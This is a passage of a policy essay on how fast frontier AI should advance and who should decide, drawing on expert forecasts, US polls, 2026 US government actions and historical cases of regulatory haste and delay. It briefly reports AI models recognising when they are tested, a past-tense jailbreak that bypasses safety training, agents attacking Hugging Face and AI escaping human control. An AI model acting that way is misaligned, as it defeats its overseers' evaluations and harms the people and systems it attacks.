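The other way out depends on what people think. If everyone sees the options as points on a line from fast to slow and prefers whatever is closest to their own favourite, nobody ranks pacing last. Majority voting among an odd number of people then produces no cycle. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no such line fits the three rankings in Condorcet's example. In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, List (2002) distinguishes agreement on substance from agreement at a "meta-level". People who disagree about the right speed can still agree that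 speed is the issue, and that may be enough for a vote to give a clear answer.

### How far apart the experts are

People disagree greatly about the inputs. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views of AI risk. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts on the subject, and the 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

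The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. The Institute expected the answer to one of the participants' best questions, due in 2030, to close only about 5% of the gap.

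The two groups also agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

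The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and found the concerned group through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement. The study therefore can't show how common either view is, but it does show that two groups' estimates can remain more than a hundredfold apart after two months of serious discussion. Under Jones's cut-offs for a risk aversion of 2, that gap would lead the groups to opposite decisions if AI only raises growth, but both would go ahead if AI also halves mortality.

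*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar diagnosis through an algorithmic analysis of arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, and less about moral values. The three regulators likewise share a goal but dispute the facts. But podcast guests may argue about predictions because values are harder to debate, and in the economic models an assumption about the value of life can matter as much as the probability of disaster.

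The Institute now runs a larger panel, which began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) used its early results to calculate that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so relying on one trusted expert would still leave a wide range of possible outcomes.

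Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert forecasts, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

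In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. These figures compare a world where progress happens to be slow with one where it happens to be fast, so they don't measure what a deliberate slowdown would achieve. A government that forces development to slow may create risks that neither scenario includes.

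Experts and the public also disagreed about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to advance more slowly, even though the public expects fewer disasters than experts do. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls, with margins of error between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points.

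| Pollster and month (2026) | Sample | What the pollster asked | Too fast, or should slow or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
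| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow developing powerful AI until their safety can be evaluated, continue, or go faster | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

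The wording probably matters a lot. CBS and Quinnipiac polled adults about a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac gave a reason for slowing or stopping, "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS gave none. None of the five questions mentioned a downside of slowing down, such as delayed medicines or a stronger China. Fox asked about the use of AI and CBS about research and development, so the polls don't show whether people want companies to delay finished models or to build new ones more slowly.

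Still, the polls suggest that a voting cycle is unlikely. In the CBS poll, 12% wanted companies to stop, 43% to slow down, 37% to keep the current pace and 7% to speed up. Quinnipiac's figures were 30%, 47%, 14% and 5%. If each poll's respondents are lined up from those who chose stopping to those who chose speeding up, the person in the middle chose slowing down. If people prefer the options closest to their own choice, slowing down would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. But the pollsters asked only for first choices, so the polls don't show how many people rank slowing down last, as Voter 3 does.

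In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Washington Post reported that Democrats were using his resistance to regulation against Republicans in the midterm campaign.

### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

A government can ignore a majority for a long time if the majority is badly organised. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation for this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and benefit 100 million people by $100 each, for a total cost of $5 billion and a total benefit of $10 billion. Each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying against the rule. A citizen has little reason even to write to a legislator, because one letter hardly changes the rule's chance of passing, and people who do nothing receive the same benefit if it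 passes. Most people therefore don't write, and legislators hear mainly from the companies.

The commercial stakes in AI are concentrated. Karpf notes that Anthropic, while preparing to go public, has spoken of a potential market of $30 trillion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down AI Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and argues that only one side "turns up organised at every stage". The essay is an advocate's summary and doesn't prove that lobbying caused any of these outcomes.

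Olson's theory also doesn't always predict a bias towards haste. The future patients whom a faster release would save are as scattered as the future victims of an accident, and neither group has a lobby. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" organised for a slower pace, although many profit from speed. The theory is best at predicting who will take part when officials settle technical details that few voters follow. Much of US policy on frontier models in 2026 was made this way.

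### What Washington decided in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order requires national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, then design a framework through which developers can volunteer unreleased models for review. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days for the review, but the final order cut this to 30, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

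The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security notes that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing or new act of Congress. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a government test of when a model becomes dangerous is what a mandatory system would need.

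Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

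The legal basis was also doubtful. US law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even when it happens inside the country. The Harvard Law Review calls this a strained fit for AI models. A rule creating a category for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would have offered a more direct route, but the Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025.

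Next, on 26 June, OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that the steps together did, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

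Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, made the same case in Lawfare in October, so the two articles count as one opinion. The Center for American Progress is also a critic of the administration. But the sequence of events supports him, because a company takes a large commercial risk if it refuses a "voluntary" request two weeks after the government has forced a rival's products off the market.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear in October, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Outsiders therefore know that officials measure cyber danger, but not how much they consider too much. They also cannot check whether officials counted what hospitals, businesses and foreign users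 lost in June and July.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed two days before the action against Anthropic. The Anthropic directive did not count as such a restriction because the models were already public, and the Institute was still watching to see whether GPT-5.6 would count.

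### Who should decide?

Companies know their own models best and can stop a release within hours. But they also make money from releases, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) objects that they decide matters of "constitutional consequence behind closed doors". Amodei would address this by letting outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks.

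Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn as much as the company's staff would depend on funders with a stake in its success, while those who earn a fifth as much would soon apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that his worry is realistic. His objection is much weaker if a law sets the evaluators' access and funding, but then companies are no longer deciding alone.

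An executive agency can act almost as fast and can use secret intelligence about foreign rivals. But a president could use this power for other ends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. That example is hypothetical, but the real administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it ordered the June restrictions, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether it was acting out of concern for safety or hostility.

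The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". It would rather companies kept sharing models voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that since 2024 has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But GPT-5.6 also went through a voluntary process, which is a problem for this alternative.

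Conner wants Congress to set the rules. It could give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, provided that the government discloses each use, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it. A legislature has the best claim to speak for the people who bear the risks, and it has to debate in public. But it is slow, and companies that will feel a rule's cost immediately have a strong incentive to lobby against it. A threshold written for one generation of models may also be useless two generations later. Congress could avoid part of this problem by voting on the premises, such as which harms count and who must prove what, and leaving an agency to apply them to each model. This is the same as settling the premises first in the discursive dilemma, and it would at least put them on record.

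The most ambitious proposal is in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both companies and governments. They argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds. Someone all sides find credible has to confirm that each is keeping to the agreed pace.

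In August, Landemore had described how to begin in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months and draft a statement of what AI should and should never do. Smaller groups would then test the draft in live online discussions with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could finally amend or replace the result. Parts of this have precedents. In 2022, Meta held online deliberations about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.

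Landemore concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the companies would control the models that summarise users' answers. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. The final text also would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate daily, and suggests that countries which refuse to take part could lose access to joint research or preferential chip supplies. But the United States and China, whose restraint matters most, would also be the hardest for other countries to punish.

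Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* questions the focus on deliberation and choosing citizens by lot, and defends a politics of "contentious publics", in which people organise around what they want and fight for it. This matters because of Olson's problem. An assembly would give unorganised people a voice only until it dissolved, and the companies would still have their lobbyists afterwards.

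Deliberation may also fail to produce agreement, as it did among the Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants. But an assembly could succeed without agreement if its members came to see full speed, pacing and a ban as points on a single scale, because a majority vote would then give a clear result. Its organisers would still have to choose whether members vote on the premises or on the conclusion, and Landemore's August plan does not specify which.

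## Why the costs of delay and the costs of haste are counted unequally

A company, an agency or a citizens' assembly deciding about a new technology can make two kinds of mistake. It can allow something that does more harm than good, which is an error of haste, or hold back something that would have done more good than harm, which is an error of delay. In drug trials, statisticians call approving a drug that doesn't work a Type I error and rejecting a drug that works a Type II error. With the same evidence, reducing the risk of one raises the risk of the other. An agency could avoid all errors of haste by rejecting every drug, or all errors of delay by approving every drug.

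Cost-benefit analysis counts a death from haste and a death from delay as equally bad, but decision-makers often have good personal reasons to count them differently.

### Blame and profit

When an approved drug kills a patient, the victim can be identified and the family may sue. Deaths caused by delay are harder to see, because the death certificate names the disease and the family may never learn that a good drug existed but had not yet reached pharmacies. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, describes such patients as buried in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that drug regulators are too cautious because these deaths go unnoticed.

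Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people. On average, approving it saves 900 − 200 = 700 lives. But suppose the official who decides gets one unit of blame for each death from the drug and only a twentieth of a unit for each death from delay. Approval then carries 200 units of expected blame and rejection only 900/20 = 45, so an official who wants to keep the job rejects the drug. Approval is the safer choice for the official only if a death from delay brings more than about 22% as much blame as a death from the drug.

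In 1986 the political scientist Kent Weaver called this behaviour blame avoidance. Voters punish losses more than they reward gains, so politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit. Ordinary moral judgement shows a similar bias. In experiments that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, many people refused a hypothetical vaccine for a child even when the disease was more likely to kill the child than the vaccine was.

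A company's incentives, by contrast, usually favor haste. Suppose a release would earn a company $300 million and benefit its customers by another $200 million, but would cause $800 million of expected damage to other people. Society would lose $300 million on average. If courts make the company pay for only a quarter of the damage, it still expects to gain $100 million, so it releases the product.

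### Thalidomide and the drug lag

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children before the company withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug never went on sale there. President Kennedy gave her a medal. People could see how much harm her delay had prevented because other countries had sold the drug.

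Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Until then, the FDA had up to 180 days to block a new drug if its maker had not shown that it was safe. The amendments removed the deadline, gave the FDA control over clinical trials and required makers to prove that a drug worked. The old law had been enough to keep thalidomide off the market, though makers could give unapproved drugs to doctors for experiments with little supervision. The new law was meant mainly to stop patients wasting money on useless drugs, and it would probably not have passed without the thalidomide disaster.

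Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, calculated what this protection cost. He built a model of drug introductions from 1948 to 1962, based on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new chemical entities (drugs with an ingredient not sold before) for each year after 1962, but the actual average was 16.

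He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less price competition. They saved at most $100–150 million a year by avoiding useless drugs, and he thought the real saving was less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all American drug spending.

The weakest part of Peltzman's estimate is its projection that the number of new drugs would have recovered without the law. The number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, before the law could have had much effect. If it would not have recovered, the law prevented about 11 new drugs a year instead of 25. However, a comparison with Britain supports a large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

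Peltzman also judged drugs partly by whether doctors kept prescribing them, which is a poor test if doctors can't tell whether a drug worked or the patient would have recovered anyway. So he checked the American Medical Association's ratings. Even on a pessimistic reading of them, eliminating all the waste on useless drugs would not have covered the losses. The article leaves out the law's effects on safety, which Peltzman estimated in a companion study. He concluded that they made the law look worse.

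By the mid-1970s, critics were calling the slowdown a "drug lag". Developing a drug had taken a couple of years in the early 1960s and by then took most of a decade, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The law survived, and Peltzman was puzzled that it remained popular. Blame avoidance is a plausible explanation, since nobody could point to the patients whom a missing drug would have saved.

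### Is the FDA too strict?

Peltzman's figures don't show whether the FDA is too strict about every kind of drug. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, however deadly the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) instead calculated, for each disease, the threshold and trial size that would minimise the expected harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They set the harm from side effects at 0.07, on a scale where death counts as 1. The harm from rejecting an effective drug depends on the severity of the disease, which they estimated from US data on deaths and disability.

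| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | US cases in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 23,000 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 78,000 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 8.9 million |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 23.7 million |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 3.7 million |

The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

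On the 2015 figures, the usual 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for five. Those five include diabetes and chronic lung disease and account for about three quarters of all the cases, though advocates of faster approval tend to cite pancreatic cancer. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial is also larger than a conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. The study therefore shows that a single standard is too cautious for people who are dying and not cautious enough for people with common, milder conditions, rather than showing a general bias towards delay.

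The thresholds depend on Montazerhodjat and Lo's assumption that half of the drugs entering these trials work. If 60% worked, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, and the FDA would approve about half of the ineffective drugs it reviewed. The calculation also leaves out the money that patients would spend on those drugs and the weaker incentive for companies to find better ones.

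Officials can move quickly when the victims of delay are in the news every day. In December 2020 the FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine about three weeks after its makers applied. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that accelerated vaccine approval had "unprecedented net benefits".

### Cold winters after Fukushima

After the nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan stopped all its nuclear power stations and replaced them with fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers attribute about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices in 21 cities, which hold 28% of Japan's population.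 The evacuation after the accident killed about 1,230 people, and nobody died of acute radiation sickness.

Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident. When they published the study in a journal in 2021, they chose a milder title and left this comparison out of the abstract. The purpose of the shutdown was to prevent another accident, so a better comparison is between the deaths it caused and the deaths it could be expected to prevent. If a second accident would also have killed about 1,230 people, the shutdown would have killed more people than it saved even if that accident had otherwise been certain. If a second accident would have killed 10,000, the shutdown would have had to lower the chance of one by about 13 percentage points over those years to save as many people as it killed. The case against the shutdown is therefore strong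 unless a much worse accident was fairly likely.

The people who died of cold belong in what FEE calls the "invisible graveyard". A statistician can estimate how many deaths higher electricity bills caused in a winter, but no journalist can name the victims.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) cites estimates that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, more than half of whom die within a year. It calculates that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life through ten years of delay from 2002.

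They also asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. In their model, the government can approve the rice at once or wait to learn whether the feared harm is real. It expects to wait ten years and sees a 50% chance that the fear is unfounded. Immediate approval is worth $2.76 billion if the rice does no harm. Waiting is better only if the feared harm is at least $1.7 billion, which they convert to $199 million a year. They treat this sum as a measure of the power of the rice's opponents.

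Both results depend on the rice having been ready in 2002, which critics deny. The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*, by researchers who study farming in poor countries, describes the 2000 prototype as having far too little beta carotene. Scientists unveiled a better version in 2005, but in the first plants bred from it, the new genes disrupted others and lowered the yield. The breeders switched to another line, which grew adequately in field trials by 2017. On this account, a faster regulator would have had nothing worth approving and would have saved few or none of the 1.4 million life-years, and the $199 million would not measure anyone's fears.

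Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the 2002 date and that regulation had slowed the breeding too. Regulators assess each insertion of the genes separately, so developing several at once is very expensive, and breeders tried them one after another. This is a fair point, but nobody has estimated how much of the lost time it explains. The critics also doubt how much the rice would help, since the body needs fat to absorb vitamin A and children who lack the vitamin often eat little fat. The Philippines has halved its rate of childhood deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes. The Indian figure is best read as an upper estimate of the cost of regulation, and the true cost may be a small fraction of it.

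### Leaded petrol and asbestos

*Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume report from the European Environment Agency (2001 and 2013), collects the opposite kind of case, in which governments acted long after the first credible signs of harm. One example is leaded petrol, which went on sale in 1923, two years after engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly. In 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. The makers suspended sales, and several scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. But a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the industry paid for much of the research that followed.

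The United States did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or two to three points per person.

Asbestos took even longer. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the danger of its dust in 1898. In 1930 a government study found lung disease in two thirds of the long-serving workers at one factory. Britain limited dust in asbestos factories the following year but did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. The Netherlands banned it in 1993. The Agency cites a Dutch study which estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link between asbestos and a rare cancer was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 victims and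 saved €19 billion.

These cases complicate the idea of the invisible graveyard, because the victims of haste can go unseen too. Thalidomide caused striking birth defects within months, so doctors could trace them to the drug. A child who loses three IQ points to lead looks like any other child, and a worker who breathes asbestos may fall ill 40 years later, when the officials who allowed it have retired. Fear of blame makes officials cautious about harms that are quick and easy to trace, but they can allow slow or thinly spread harms for decades at little risk to themselves.

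The Agency chose cases in which the warnings had proved right, so its report can't show how often warnings are right. In a chapter of the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to fill this gap by examining 88 alleged false alarms, in which regulators had supposedly acted against a danger that did not exist. They concluded that only four really were false alarms. This is evidence against the view that governments constantly ban harmless things. But a regulator can be right about a danger and still respond in a way that does more harm than good, and this definition leaves out such cases. Japan's nuclear shutdown, for example, would not count as a false alarm, because reactors do melt down.

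### Why AI may be different

Many harms from AI resemble these cases. If a model gives bad medical advice or helps criminals attack a bank, investigators can trace some of the damage, and the company can withdraw or repair the model. Drug approval is a reasonable guide for such harms. It also suggests that different uses of AI should face different standards, since a tool for people with no other treatment deserves a more lenient test than one for healthy people.

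The worst harms from AI, unlike those from earlier hazardous products, might leave society unable to recover. Thalidomide, lead and asbestos injured many people for life, but each killed or injured a limited number, and governments could stop new exposure once they understood the danger. Societies went on to count the victims, compensate some of them and write better rules. If an AI system permanently took control from people, nobody could withdraw it or learn from the mistake. Regulators can't work out the right balance between haste and delay from past cases if one possible error would leave no chance to correct it.

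Fear of blame may make drug regulators too cautious about side effects, but it gives officials little reason to be cautious about human extinction. An official may lose a job if hackers use a newly approved model to shut down a hospital. After extinction, nobody would be left to blame the official, and before it there are no victims to show on television. The patients whom faster AI progress might cure are just as invisible, but officials can already see the money that companies are making and the progress of foreign rivals.

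### Companies, regulators and hospitals

AI companies probably favour haste, because they earn money as soon as they release a model, while other people bear much of the damage if it goes wrong. The makers of thalidomide, leaded petrol and asbestos had similar incentives. There is strong evidence for AI companies' incentives but mixed evidence about how they behave. OpenAI delayed GPT-4 and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, but neither case shows whether a company would slow development. Nobody has yet measured AI companies' errors of haste and delay as Peltzman and others did for drugs.

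A drug stays off the US market until the FDA approves it, so an FDA official who does nothing can make only errors of delay. Doing nothing about AI can lead only to errors of haste, because an AI model can go on sale in the United States unless the government intervenes. If officials prefer mistakes of inaction, that preference will slow drugs but speed up AI, so the drug lag doesn't show that AI regulators will be too cautious.

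The US government's behaviour in 2026 fits this picture only in part. The Commerce Department intervened against Anthropic in June, apparently because of the reported jailbreak, but the president later rejected a general slowdown. Blame avoidance would predict both strictness about a danger that someone has just reported and tolerance of one that has not yet appeared. But these are a few decisions by a single administration that also had other motives, so the evidence for any consistent bias among AI regulators is weak.

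Hospitals probably lean towards delay when a new technology affects treatment. Peltzman found evidence of this while testing whether expert buyers avoided useless drugs. One year after their introduction, new drugs from 1960–62 had 14.0% of sales in their categories outside hospitals but only 5.6% inside hospitals. Three years later the hospital share had doubled to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% outside, so the hospitals had not been better at spotting useless drugs. Peltzman suggested that large institutions fear a wrong decision that would harm many patients and attract publicity, though he thought slow committees might also explain the delay.

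This evidence is more than sixty years old and concerns drugs, so it supports only a cautious guess about AI. A hospital also has reasons to hurry when AI cuts its costs and any mistakes would be hard to trace. It might be too quick to adopt a system that writes doctors' notes and too slow to adopt one that reads scans.

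## Deciding before the evidence is in

Officials can balance errors of haste against errors of delay only if they know roughly how harmful a technology is, and they often find out only after millions of people depend on it. Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, called this the "dilemma of control", and later writers named it the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but cannot predict its social effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much of the economy relies on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

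*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds a political reason. People and institutions adapt to a technology, and those who profit from it organise to defend it. This is Olson's problem again, since a product has no owners until someone builds it.

Neither half of the dilemma always holds. Scientists warned about leaded petrol within about two years of its going on sale, so governments' failure to act was not due to ignorance. Grünenthal could withdraw thalidomide fairly quickly after four years on the market, because doctors had other sedatives to prescribe.

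Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could later reverse, correct or adapt, rather than rely on better forecasting. That way, they could still control a technology once it was in wide use. A hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans would follow this advice by keeping enough radiologists to manage without it.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may choose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition, which *The California Report on Frontier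 AI Policy* (2025) quotes at length, was blunter about waiting, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could "even make mitigation impossible".

Collingridge worried that society would come to understand a technology but be unable to change it. With AI, society may not reach that understanding in time, because the evidence concerns models that companies have already replaced. Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. That may still be true, but an official who consulted their report after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was relying on evidence more than six months old.

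In July 2026 a United Nations panel reached much the same view. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The two reports are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he goes further and says that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

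Evidence about AI is missing for several reasons, and waiting helps with some more than others. Tests before release are unreliable. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Waiting would give researchers time to develop better tests. Some harms, however, appear only when people use a model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, yet scored about the same on standard benchmarks. Other evidence already exists, but only the companies have it. A government could get it without waiting or releasing models more widely, by requiring companies to report it.

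### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions such as building on wild land, which a developer can postpone but not undo. They showed that if better information is coming, an ordinary expected-value calculation makes the irreversible step look too attractive, because it leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which economists call the option value of waiting.

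Suppose a society is deciding whether to adopt an AI system that it could never remove. The system is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is harmful, and there is an 80% chance that it is safe. The expected value of adopting it now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Society could also wait for one period, but a safe system would then be worth only 90.

If society learns during the wait whether the system is safe, it adopts only a safe one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. If it learns nothing, it faces the same risk for a smaller benefit, and waiting is worth 72 − 60 = 12. The option value is the difference, 60, which is the expected harm society avoids by learning the truth.

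A third possibility is a trial at one-tenth scale. If the system is safe, society gains 10 at once and adopts the other nine tenths later, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, for a total of 91. If the system is harmful, society loses 30 and doesn't adopt the rest. A trial that always shows whether the system is safe is therefore worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 30 = 66.8.

| | Time alone reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
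|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait one period | 72 | 12 |
| Run a one-tenth trial | 66.8 | 66.8 |

Waiting is the best choice in one column and the worst in the other because the columns assume different ways of learning. The benefits, harms and probabilities are the same in both. Learning by waiting means finding out about a technology as time passes at the present level of use, while learning by doing means finding out by using more of it. Someone unsure which applies can put a probability on it. Waiting is better than adopting now if the chance that time alone will reveal the truth is above 13%, but it is better than the trial only if that chance is above 91%.

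### Learning by waiting

Much of the economic case for adopting AI slowly comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely.

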